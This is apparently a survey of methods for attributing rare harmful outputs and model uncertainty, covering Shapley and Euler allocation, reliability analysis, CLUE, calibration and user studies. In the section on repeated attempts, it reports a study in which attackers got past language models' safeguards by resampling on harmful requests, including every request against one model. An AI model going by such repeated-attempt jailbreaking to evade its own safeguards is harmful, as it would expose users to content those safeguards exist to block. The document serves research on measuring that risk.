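"Share of the tail" is still ambiguous. *A tale of two allocations* (Mohammed and Furman, 2026) compares two definitions. A part's share of risk capital is its average size in the tail divided by the average total in the tail. Its expected tail contribution is found by taking its fraction of the total in each tail case, then averaging those fractions.

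Suppose the tail holds two equally likely outcomes: a loss of 10, of which part i causes 2, and a loss of 90, of which it causes 72. Its share of risk capital is 74/100, or 74%. Its fractions of the two losses are 20% and 80%, so its expected contribution is 50%. In general, with Rᵢ = Lᵢ/L, the difference is

Cov(L, Rᵢ | tail) / E[L | tail]

and is positive if the part tends to cause a larger fraction of the larger losses. Mohammed and Furman prove that the two shares agree at every threshold beyond a given point exactly when the part's expected fraction, given the total, is constant from there on.

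They also prove that, as the threshold moves further out, the relationship between the two shares depends on the ratio of expected shortfall to value-at-risk. If the ratio stays bounded, as it does in all the standard models of tails, then whenever one share converges, the other converges to the same limit. If the ratio tends to 1, as it does for normal losses, and the parts are non-negative, the gap between the shares disappears even if neither share converges. If the ratio grows without bound, one share can converge while the other oscillates forever. In practice, then, the disagreement matters mostly at finite thresholds, which are the only ones anyone can measure. The share of risk capital suits a developer who wants to reduce total damage, while the expected contribution suits someone who wants to know what a typical harmful incident looks like.

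### Why a neural network needs another scheme

In a transformer, every layer adds to the same vector, so a token's logit is a sum of the layers' contributions, apart from a final rescaling. A researcher could average each layer's contribution over the prompts that produce the highest logits, and these averages would sum to the average logit over those prompts. But they would not be derivatives of that average logit, because changing an early layer also changes what the later layers contribute.

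The outcome usually isn't a sum of separate contributions from each input feature. In the earlier example, Y = 10a + (1 + 4b)e, feature b multiplies the noise e, so no part of Y belongs to b alone. Tasche warns that the case for the Euler allocation depends heavily on the loss being linear in its parts. A probability of harm also lacks the required scaling, since it can't keep doubling without exceeding 1.

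Fixed offsets are enough to break the method. Sui and Tang (2026), in *RiskTrace*, consider a bank whose required capital, given positions w₁ and w₂, is

K = max{ 2 + w₁ + w₂, 1 + 3w₁ + 2w₂ }

With both positions equal to 1, the capital is 6. An empty bank already needs 2, so the positions add 4. The Euler shares are 3 and 2, and their sum of 5 matches neither the total capital nor the added amount. The Shapley shares are 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4. The Euler shares fail to add up in seven of the eleven financial rules that Sui and Tang analysed. The Shapley shares add up in all eleven, although the proofs for three of them cover only a restricted range of cases. Like the capital rule in this example, a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, computes a function made of linear pieces with offsets.

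Shapley values are so robust here because they require only a value for every set of features, with no derivatives or scaling. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, uses the value function

v(S) = ρ( f(X_S, x′) )

where ρ is a risk measure such as expected shortfall, the features in S vary at random, and the rest stay at constant baseline values x′. The features can also be fixed and the noise random, as in the example above.

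The two schemes can disagree even when both apply. For two independent assets with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the total has a standard deviation of 5, the Euler shares are 1.8 and 3.2, and the Shapley shares are 2 and 3. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Euler share as a quick approximation to the Shapley share of a standard deviation. In the paper's simulation of 25 risk factors, the two shares roughly agreed for the largest factors but had opposite signs for two of the smallest.

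Chen applied the Shapley method to a small neural network that predicted the daily returns of Tesla and Google from those of 12 industries. Chen divided the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of days among the 12 industries and a thirteenth feature, the network's prediction error. In 2023, the prediction error received the largest share of Google's risk, which an attribution restricted to the network's inputs would have missed. Nobody knows the correct split, and Chen's evidence for the shares is that they fit financial common sense, for example in giving Google more exposure to technology than Tesla.

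### The tail split of the two-feature example

Any output above 14 counts as harmful in the earlier example. Here are the Shapley shares for four choices of value function, with an absent feature set to 0:

| Quantity | Neither | a alone | b alone | Both | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Expected shortfall (99.9%) | 3.4 | 13.4 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 10 | 13.5 |
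| Probability of harm | about 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0026 | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.107 |

Feature a adds 0.00003 to the probability of harm if it comes first and about 0.209 if it comes after b, which averages 0.105. Feature b adds 0.0026 if it comes first and 0.212 if it comes after a, which averages 0.107. The two features therefore contribute almost equally to the probability of harm, whereas the attributions of the mean and the variance each assigned zero to one of them.

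About 99% of the risk exists only when both a and b are present, so removing either one eliminates almost all of it. The equal shares don't show this, because they would be nearly the same if a and b each added about 0.106 regardless of the other. In that case, removing one would only halve the risk. A team choosing what to fix should therefore look at the four values of v as well as the two shares.

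The expected shortfall, which is the average size of the worst outcomes, has no such interaction. Feature a raises it by 10 by shifting the whole distribution up, and b raises it by 13.5 by widening the noise, regardless of which is added first. Whether two causes of tail risk interact can therefore depend on whether the risk is measured by expected shortfall or by the probability of crossing a fixed threshold.

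### What reliability engineers measure

Engineers define a failure as an output Y above a threshold t, and they have several ways to measure what influences its probability. The simplest is a derivative. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (2025) treats sensitivity as the rate at which the failure probability changes with a parameter of the system. For a normal output with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (t − μ)/σ be the distance to the threshold in standard deviations, and let φ be the standard normal density. Then

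∂P/∂μ = φ(z)/σ and ∂P/∂σ = z φ(z)/σ

The derivative with respect to the standard deviation is z times the derivative with respect to the mean. With feature a alone, z is 4, so a small increase in the standard deviation raises the probability of harm four times as much as an equal increase in the mean. With both features, z is 0.8 and the mean has the larger effect. An explanation of the mean therefore leaves out more when the harm is rarer.

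A derivative describes only small changes around one setting. To cover the whole range of the inputs, engineers can define a variable that is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, then divide its variance among the inputs with the Sobol' indices or Shapley shares from the previous section. If the probability of failure is p, this variance is p(1 − p). *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) calls the Shapley version "target Shapley effects" and distinguishes it from conditional analysis, the study of how the inputs influence the output once failure has happened.

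They tested the method on a simple model of a river that floods when its water level exceeds a dyke 54.5 metres high, which happens with probability 0.0045. Earlier work had found that the water level depends mostly on the flow rate and the downstream level of the river. Riverbed friction matters much more for flooding than for the water level. For flooding, the method assigned 24.3% to the flow rate, 22.6% to the friction coefficient of the riverbed and 16.7% to the downstream level.

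The other three inputs received about 12% each, which Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute to interactions. This is hard to believe for the length of the river stretch, which varies by at most 0.2%, enough to change the water level by two or three millimetres. The more likely cause is their estimator, which compares each case with its nearest neighbours in the data. With several inputs, those neighbours may be far away. The result for friction is more plausible, since the standard deviation of the friction coefficient is almost a quarter of its mean.

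*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* avoids nearest neighbours with a formula that follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(failure | x) = p · f(x | failure) / f(x)

where f(x) is the density of the inputs overall and f(x | failure) their density among failures. An input influences failure to the extent that these densities differ, so a collection of failures is enough if the overall distribution is known. In the two-feature example, if a and b are fair coin flips, both are present in a quarter of all inputs but in 99% of the harmful ones.

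### What heavy tails break

Now let the noise e follow a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose density is 1/(2 + e²)^(3/2). For large e this falls off like 1/e³. The variance is the integral of e² times the density, which behaves like the integral of 1/e and is infinite. Expected shortfall requires only e times the density, which behaves like 1/e² and has a finite integral. The exact value is

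ES_α(e) = √( 2α / (1 − α) )

or 44.7 at the 99.9% level, where the value-at-risk is 22.3. The ratio of about 2 agrees with a general result that Mohammed and Furman use: if the probability of exceeding x falls off like 1/x^k, with k above 1, the ratio tends to k/(k − 1).

An attribution of the variance no longer exists, because b's share would be infinity minus infinity. Software would not report an error, because any actual sample has a finite variance that a Shapley calculation can divide. But the result would keep growing with the sample size and depend mostly on a few extreme draws.

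The tail measures are still finite. The shares of expected shortfall are now 10 for a and 179 for b, compared with 10 and 13.5 under normal noise. The shares of the probability of harm change far less, to 0.113 and 0.138. Heavy tails mainly affect how bad the harmful outputs are, so b now dominates only if the measure counts severity. With one degree of freedom, expected shortfall is infinite as well, and only quantiles and probabilities can still be used.

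### Repeated attempts

A heavy tail can also arise from differences between prompts. If one attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But when researchers averaged over many problems, success improved much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why.

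If f(p) is the density of success probabilities across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is

∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with a tiny p contribute, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) behaves like C p^(b−1) near zero, the integral is approximately

C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Each problem improves exponentially, but the hardest ones keep the average failure rate on a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: the power law appears only if the density has this form near zero. (They state both results for minus the log of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are rare.)

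Two sets of problems can have the same average success rate on a single attempt but very different failure rates after many attempts. If every problem in one set has a success probability p of 0.5, and p in the other set is spread evenly between 0 and 1, both sets average 50%. After ten attempts, the average failure rate is 0.1% in the first set and 9% in the second. After a hundred, it is about 10⁻³⁰ in the first and still 1% in the second.

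Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from the Pythia language models on 128 mathematics problems, and from several companies' models on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting past the model's safeguards. Individual problems and requests followed exponentials, while the averages mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception because attackers succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average down.

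The theorem is of limited use for rare harm because it describes large k, when most requests have already succeeded and only the most resistant remain. When kp is small for every prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about kp, so the average chance over prompts is about k times the mean per-prompt risk. That mean is then enough to predict the overall rate, but not to identify which prompts are dangerous.

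### Too few observations in the tail

Every quantity in this section is harder to estimate than to define. If failures have probability p, a sample of n cases contains about np failures, and the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred failures. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, estimating that risk to within 10% takes about 100 million responses to that prompt, even before dividing the risk among its causes.

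One of Il Idrissi and colleagues' attribution algorithms goes through every order of adding the inputs, which multiplies the number of simulations by more than 32 million when there are ten inputs. Sampling a few orders at random makes the computation feasible but less precise. For a sum, the Euler shares of expected shortfall are simple averages over the tail cases, but Tasche reports from earlier work that they too are very volatile. With the t-distributed noise above, the observations in the tail have infinite variance, so one new extreme case can change the shares substantially.

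Importance sampling reduces the number of draws needed by taking more cases from the dangerous region and giving each a smaller weight to compensate. With normal noise and a alone, estimating the probability of harm to within 10% takes about 3 million ordinary draws. Centering the noise at 4 instead of 0 and reweighting the draws reduces this to about 450. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) reuses the draws from such an estimate to compute the Shapley shares without running the model again. The method requires knowing the probability of each draw and roughly where the failures are. An engineer often knows both, but a developer looking for an unknown kind of harmful response may not know which region to sample.

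The alternative is to assume a shape for the tail, as forecasts of harmful outputs based on extreme value theory also do. Schaeffer and colleagues note that n samples per problem are too few to distinguish success probabilities between 0 and 1/n. They count the problems in that range and fit a smooth distribution that puts the same fraction there. On synthetic data with a known power law, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the success curve. Within that range, the shape of the fitted distribution comes entirely from the assumed formula.

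## Testing uncertainty attributions against known sources and with users

An attribution can divide a model's uncertainty exactly and still point to the wrong feature, because the division depends on estimates and on choices such as the baseline. Nobody knows the right attribution for a real prediction, so researchers create cases where they do know it. They add noise that depends on chosen features, leave one kind of example out of the training data, or disturb a single input, and check whether the attribution identifies what they changed. They also test whether explanations help people predict when a model will be unsure.

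### CLUE: searching for a similar input without the doubt

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) in *Getting a CLUE*. When a classifier is uncertain about an input, CLUE looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the classifier certain. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might close the gap at the top. The difference between the original image and the altered one is the explanation.

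Changing the pixels directly works badly. The gradient of the entropy gives the direction in which it falls fastest, but a step in that direction adds meaningless speckles, which make the classifier confident without making the digit any clearer. CLUE avoids this by using a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an input into a short code z, and a decoder D turns codes back into inputs. Because the decoder has learned from real data, its outputs tend to look realistic. CLUE starts from the code of the original input x₀ and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

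H(y | D(z)) + λ ‖D(z) − x₀‖₁

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the new input, and the second is the total absolute change from the original. A larger λ keeps the new input closer to the original but removes less uncertainty.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on data whose true uncertainty they could compute. They trained a separate generative model on a real dataset and treated it as the truth. They then used artificial data from this model to train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, and checked whether CLUE's changes reduced the uncertainty under the true model, not just the network's estimate of it. For epistemic uncertainty, which the true model doesn't have, they measured how much the network's prediction error fell.

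"Getting a CLUE: A Method for Explaining Uncertainty Estimates" compares CLUE with a single step along the gradient ("local sensitivity") and with U-FIDO, which replaces some features with values from a generative model. The paper used five datasets and two types of uncertainty, which gave ten comparisons. When the score combined the uncertainty removed with the distance from the original input, CLUE won four comparisons outright and U-FIDO also won four. CLUE's clearest advantage was on images of digits, which have 784 pixels. U-FIDO won both comparisons on the smallest dataset, which has four features.

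### What CLUE's users could predict

In the main user study, 40 graduate students in machine learning predicted whether a model would be certain or uncertain about a new case. The cases came from law school records and from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. For each of 18 questions, participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about. The four groups of ten differed only in which certain case they saw.

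| Source of the certain case | All questions | Model certain about the new case | Model uncertain about the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Chosen by a person | 62% | 38% | 93% |
| Random | 62% | 31% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 53% | 21% | 93% |

CLUE's overall lead is large. Always answering "certain" would have scored 56%, better than the group that saw local sensitivity explanations. But the right-hand columns show that CLUE's advantage came entirely from cases in which the model was certain. Participants recognised nearly all the uncertain cases with any of the methods, and the group with random examples recognised every one. Antorán and colleagues suggest that this was because a pilot participant had matched each new case with a similar uncertain example. CLUE therefore reduced false alarms, but the study could show little about whether it also helps people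 notice uncertainty they would otherwise miss.

In a smaller study, Antorán and colleagues deliberately created the cause of a network's uncertainty. They kept only the fours, sevens and nines from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and deleted 520 sevens that had a dash through the stem or closely resembled those that did. They did the same for fours with closed tops. The network was then unsure about such digits at test time. Five students who saw labelled examples predicted the network's certainty with 67% accuracy, and five others who also saw CLUE's explanations reached 88%. With groups this small, the result is only suggestive.

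The two studies show that a well-chosen contrast helps people predict uncertainty. Neither included a group that saw ordinary explanations of the model's predictions, so they don't show whether the contrast helps more than those explanations would.

One uncertain input can also have several explanations. For one woman in the COMPAS data, CLUE could make the model certain by changing her prior convictions and the severity of her charge, or by changing her sex and age range. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) developed three extensions of CLUE in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*. δ-CLUE starts several searches within a fixed distance of the original code, and ∇-CLUE rewards the results for differing from one another. GLAM-CLUE learns a single shift in the code for a whole group, such as all uncertain fours, which makes explanations about 200 times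 faster to produce after training. Ley and colleagues measured diversity, distance and speed but ran no new user study, and they say more experiments with people would be desirable.

### Explaining a variance output

CLUE needs a generative model and a separate search for every input. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, propose something much simpler, called variance feature attribution. They give a network that predicts a number a second output, for the variance of its prediction. Training begins with the ordinary squared error and then switches to minimising

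Σ [ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / σ²(x) ]

where μ(x) is the predicted mean and σ²(x) the predicted variance. For a given x, the expression is smallest when σ²(x) equals the average squared error there, so the network learns to predict a large variance where its errors tend to be large. Any standard attribution method can then explain the variance output in the same way as it would explain the mean. The variance represents noise that the network has learned from its data, so the method covers aleatoric uncertainty only.

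In the main test, Iversen and colleagues generated data with 75 independent features, of which 70 determined the mean of the outcome and five determined the size of the noise. Attributing the variance output with an approximation of Shapley values identified all five noise features, while attributing the mean output identified none of them. The design partly explains this contrast, because no feature affected both the mean and the noise. Still, the result confirms that attributing point predictions can miss the sources of uncertainty in a trained network, as the theory predicts.

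They compared the method with CLUE and with InfoSHAP, a version of the entropy-based Shapley values that uses a second model trained to predict the size of the first model's errors. Each method's score is the fraction of the five noise features that it ranks among its top five for an input, averaged over all test inputs.

| Method | Simple noise | Complex noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance output with Shapley values | 0.85 | 0.70 |
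| Variance output with Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CLUE | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A random ranking would score 5/75, or about 0.07, so CLUE did no better than chance. The comparison puts CLUE at a disadvantage because its inventors designed it for uncertain inputs. When Iversen and colleagues averaged the attributions over the 200 most uncertain inputs, CLUE found most of the noise features, but it did worse on random inputs and on inputs with low uncertainty. The autoencoder may also have contributed to the poor score. Independent features are hard to compress, so the decoder's output is likely to differ from the original in many features unrelated to uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues had seen similar errors when their autoencoders were too small.

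InfoSHAP's lower score is also hard to interpret. InfoSHAP explained boosted decision trees while the other methods explained a neural network, so the difference in models could account for part of the gap. When Iversen and colleagues added five noise features to real datasets and copied each training example 50 times, InfoSHAP matched the best method on two of three datasets with complex noise.

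They also built an image test, MNIST+U. Each picture contains a white digit, which sets the mean of the label, and a grey digit, which sets its standard deviation. If the white digit is 7 and the grey digit is 2, the label is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 2, and a good explanation of the uncertainty should highlight the 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network one layer at a time and divides it among the neurons that contributed, gave the best results. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, assigned similar amounts to both digits. Both methods explained the same variance output, so the quality of an explanation depends on the attribution method as well as the quantity being explained.

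Results were weaker on real data without planted noise. Iversen and colleagues disturbed the three features that each method ranked highest and measured how much the correlation between the predicted variance and the model's actual errors fell. It fell by 0.17 for the Shapley version on data about controlling an aircraft's ailerons. On a set of 1,599 red wines, the average change was close to zero for every method. The explanations may have been wrong, or the network may have learned too little about the noise for any explanation to matter.

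### Shifted and missing features

Epistemic uncertainty needs different tests because it comes from a lack of suitable training data. A common way to create it is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and use. One experiment with the entropy-based Shapley values used boosted trees trained on four small classification datasets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes, and added Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature of the test data. The shares of the noisy features became large, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even though their values rarely left the range seen in training. A share can be negative because noise can also push an input into a region where the model is more confident. The experiment didn't compare the results with attributions of the prediction, which might have changed as well.

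They also tested the method on simulated data with a known source of noise. Of the ten features, five affected only the variance of the outcome and five affected only its mean. The attributions of variance clustered around zero for the features that affected only the mean, and the attributions of the mean clustered around zero for the others. With half the feature values deleted at random, the method still ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

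To test their covariance-based attributions, Bley and colleagues trained five image networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, leaving out every picture with eyeglasses. On test pictures with eyeglasses, the attributions assigned much of the disagreement between the networks to the glasses. After the networks were trained further on the missing pictures, the glasses' share fell and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. In an equivalent experiment with hats, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3%.

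This is a realistic use of an uncertainty attribution, since it could tell a developer what data to collect. But Bley and colleagues examined only the 100 pictures for which the extra training had reduced uncertainty most, because the missing feature was very likely to have caused the uncertainty in those pictures. A developer who doesn't know what is missing cannot make that selection, and would have to read explanations of many pictures that are uncertain for other reasons.

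In a second application, where nobody had planted the cause of the uncertainty, Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to forecast German electricity prices and explained the networks' disagreement during a storm in February 2020. High renewable production and low demand contributed strongly to the uncertainty, especially in combination around midnight. This led them to hypothesize that the uncertainty depended on residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. When they checked the whole month, uncertainty did tend to rise as residual demand fell, although that month included the storm.

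### Removing the features that an attribution blames

Feature flipping can test an attribution even when the true source of the uncertainty is unknown. The tester replaces features with plausible values one after another, starting with the feature that has the largest share of the uncertainty, and records the remaining uncertainty after each step. If the attribution is right, the uncertainty should fall quickly, so the curve of remaining uncertainty should have a small area under it.

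Bley and colleagues applied the test to seven datasets, using the 100 most uncertain test cases in each. For ensembles of ten networks, their best method, which takes the variance of each feature's LRP share, had the lowest average area, at 0.269. Applying LRP directly to the variance of the predictions gave 0.288, a sampling approximation of Shapley values gave 0.303, and simple sensitivity analysis gave 0.482. When random dropout replaced the separately trained networks, their method again had the lowest area, at 0.354 compared with 0.398 for direct LRP. The gains over direct LRP are modest. All the methods compared explained the variance, so the test doesn't show whether explaining uncertainty is more useful than explaining predictions.

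Removing a feature can also create new uncertainty. If a tester replaces a wine's alcohol content, the new value may not fit the wine's density and sugar content, and the model's uncertainty may rise because its training data included no such wine. The curve then reflects both the uncertainty removed and the uncertainty added. Bley and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing replacement values that depended on the remaining features, but the quality of these draws depends on how well the tester has estimated the way the features vary together.

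### Five properties and eight metrics

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues published a benchmark that tests uncertainty attributions for five properties. Correctness means the explanation reflects how the model arrives at its uncertainty. Consistency means repeating the procedure gives the same explanation, and continuity means similar inputs get similar explanations. Compactness means a few features receive most of the attributed uncertainty. Conveyance, which they added themselves, means an increase in a feature's uncertainty shows up in that feature's share of the attribution.

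They tested Bley and colleagues' method, keeping only the variance of each feature's share. To create an ensemble from one network, they ran it repeatedly while switching off either random neurons (dropout) or random weights (dropconnect). They combined each technique with several attribution methods, including Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The data were images of digits and wine measurements with 11 features. They trained and tested five times, using 100 test cases each time.

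| Property | Metric | Best on wine | Best on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Feature flipping | Integrated Gradients, dropconnect | GradientSHAP, dropconnect |
| Consistency | Repeatability, by cosine | Integrated Gradients, dropconnect | LRP, dropout |
| Consistency | Repeatability, by rank | Integrated Gradients, dropconnect | All tied |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | Sampled Shapley values, dropout | Nearly all tied |
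| Compactness | Complexity | Input × Gradient, dropconnect | LRP, dropout |
| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, dropout | GradientSHAP, dropout |
| Conveyance | Conveyance similarity, by cosine | Integrated Gradients, dropconnect | Input × Gradient, dropconnect |
| Conveyance | Conveyance similarity, by rank | Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, dropconnect | Most methods near the maximum with dropconnect |

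Cosine similarity compares the overall pattern of two sets of shares, while rank correlation compares only their order. Complexity is the entropy of the shares, so lower is better. Relative rank improvement measures how far a feature rises in the ranking after a disturbance. Conveyance similarity compares the attribution with a formula that approximates how random changes inside the network should spread to the explanation. GradientSHAP, run only on digits, uses gradients to approximate Shapley values.

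On wine, Integrated Gradients was best or tied for best on six of the eight metrics. No method led as clearly on digits. Dropconnect beat dropout on feature flipping for both datasets, but the comparison was uneven because Schiller and colleagues, to reduce computation, applied dropconnect only to the last layer. Restricting it to that layer also makes the approximation behind conveyance similarity more accurate, which probably explains much of dropconnect's lead on that metric.

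The benchmark included two methods that should fail, LIME and sampled Shapley values, because they draw random samples, which breaks an assumption of the covariance method. On the wine dataset, the rank correlation between repeated runs was about 0.01 for sampled Shapley values and 0.12 for LIME, compared with at least 0.96 for the other methods. Rerunning the sampled Shapley method therefore produced an essentially unrelated ranking of the features.

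Yet sampled Shapley values still scored well on several metrics, despite their nearly random ranking. Their repeatability, measured by cosine similarity, was 0.96 because their shares were almost equal, and two lists of nearly equal positive numbers have a high cosine similarity whatever their order. Their complexity was 2.38, and eleven exactly equal shares would give 2.40. They also had the best continuity score. In feature flipping with dropconnect, they scored 0.94, and the best method scored 0.89. If a nearly random ranking comes that close to the best one, small differences in feature flipping are weak evidence that one explanation is more correct than another.

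A different weakness of relative rank improvement is that it weights falls in rank more heavily than rises. A feature that rises from 11th place to 1st scores 0.91, but one that falls from 1st to 11th scores −10. Random rankings of eleven features would therefore average about −0.65. In the wine test, which moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean, sampled Shapley values scored −0.50, close to that random average, while the three best methods scored about 0.7. In the digits test, which inverted the colours of 25 patches in each image, every method had a negative average. The attributions may have failed to reflect the disturbance, or inverting patches may be a poor way to create uncertainty in an image.

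Schiller and colleagues also compared the two kinds of conveyance metric. These should be related, but for every method the correlation between them across test cases was close to zero. The researchers conclude that the metrics measure different aspects of conveyance. It's also possible that at least one of them doesn't measure conveyance at all, and the benchmark has no independent answer that could show which explanation is right.

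Agreement between attribution methods was also low. For most metrics, the correlation between different methods' scores across test cases was below 0.5. Feature flipping was the exception on wine, at 0.82, but its correlation on digits was only 0.04. How consistently a metric ranked the methods across test cases also depended on the data. Feature flipping had a consistency of 0.85 on wine and 0.26 on digits, while conveyance similarity was at about 0.8 on both.

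Tests with planted causes avoid some of these problems because the tester knows which feature should rank first, but the planted noise is very orderly. In Iversen and colleagues' synthetic data, five independent features control the noise, the model receives all of them, and there are tens of thousands of examples, enough to learn the pattern. Real uncertainty can come from mislabelled examples, a combination of ordinary features, or a fact missing from the input. In the last case, no attribution to the inputs can identify the true cause. Failing a planted test is therefore strong evidence against a method for that kind of data, but passing one shows only that the method works when the cause is simple and present in the inputs.

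### Do explanations of uncertainty help people?

Few other user studies have tested explanations of uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers saw the words that mattered most for a text classifier's prediction and guessed the predicted label. They then saw the prediction, its confidence and the words that lowered that confidence, and judged whether removing those words would raise it. They did better on the second task, and 71% wanted explanations of uncertainty as well as of the label. The preference is informative, but comparing accuracy on the two tasks is not, because guessing a label is a different task from answering a yes-or-no question about words the method had selected for lowering confidence.

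*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a study in which five medical experts answered questions about images of blood cells. The nine questions covered correct predictions with low uncertainty, wrong predictions with high uncertainty, and wrong predictions with low uncertainty. When the experts saw only the prediction and an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. They then saw explanations of the uncertainty. In four instances, experts said they were more confident because the explanation matched their own sources of doubt. Such agreement could increase experts' confidence without improving their accuracy, and a study of five people is too small to show whether accuracy also improved.

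*Why not both?* (2023) compared explanations of predictions with plain uncertainty scores. The explanations improved people's understanding of the model, including their ability to predict its behaviour, but the uncertainty scores did not. The study didn't test explanations of uncertainty, so it can't show which kind of explanation is better. Because explanations of predictions helped, a study of uncertainty explanations needs to include them as a comparison.

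None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps people anticipate a rare harmful output. The uncertain cases were mostly common. Antorán and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds so that about a fifth of the test inputs counted as uncertain. The blood-cell study came closest by including wrong predictions with low uncertainty, but the researchers had picked those errors in advance. In ordinary use, CLUE would explain only inputs above the uncertainty threshold, so it would never explain a confident mistake.

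## Observational studies of where confidence is wrong

To find a model's confident mistakes, researchers must compare its confidence with its accuracy on each kind of input. They can do this by observing the model, without changing anything inside it.

An overall calibration score can hide errors in a model's confidence on particular groups of questions. Suppose a model answers two equally large groups of questions with 80% confidence every time, and is right 95% of the time on the first group and 65% on the second. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is 15 points too low on the first group and 15 points too high on the second. Ordinary recalibration can't fix this because it adjusts confidence using only the original score, which is the same for every question. Setting confidence to each group's accuracy would reduce the Brier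 score, the average squared error of the confidence, from 0.16 to 0.1375.

### Calibration error by age

Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, measure calibration against a chosen variable V, such as a person's age:

VCE(v) = | P(correct | V = v) − E[confidence | V = v] |

The variable-based calibration error is the average of this quantity over the population. In the example above, with the group as V, it is 15%.

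They prove that a classifier with K classes can have an expected calibration error of zero and a variable-based error of ½ − 1/(2K), which is 25% for two classes. Their construction is a more extreme version of the example. Confidence is always close to 75%, but the model is always right for half the population and right half the time for the rest. Conversely, if a model is right 75% of the time at every age but gives 50% confidence to a random half of cases and 100% to the others, its error by age is zero and its ordinary calibration error is 25%. The two measures are equal if the model is overconfident at every age and at every level of confidence, because both then reduce to average confidence minus accuracy.

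One of their case studies is a neural network that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Method | Ordinary calibration error | Calibration error by age |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Recalibration by confidence score | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Separate recalibration by age group | 1.64% | 2.11% |

The network made most of its errors on people around 50, but its confidence hardly varied with age. After ordinary recalibration it was overconfident for people between about 35 and 65 and underconfident for everyone else. Kelly and Smyth corrected this by using a decision tree to split people by age and recalibrating each group separately.

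Some models have smaller hidden errors. For a network that predicted heart disease, the error by age after recalibration was only 2.04%, compared with an ordinary error of 0.74%. For a language model that rated Yelp reviews, the error by review length fell from 1.93% to 0.37% with ordinary recalibration alone.

### Difficulty and language

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. They asked 11 models from 2025 or earlier to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and to state their confidence that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.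 When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The five reasoning models' confidence followed the true probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models.

Difficulty also complicates comparisons between languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% of the time in the African languages, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy in English matched accuracy in the African languages. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult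 in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. But the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison cannot show how much of the remaining gap is due to less informative confidence and how much to the questions being harder for the models.

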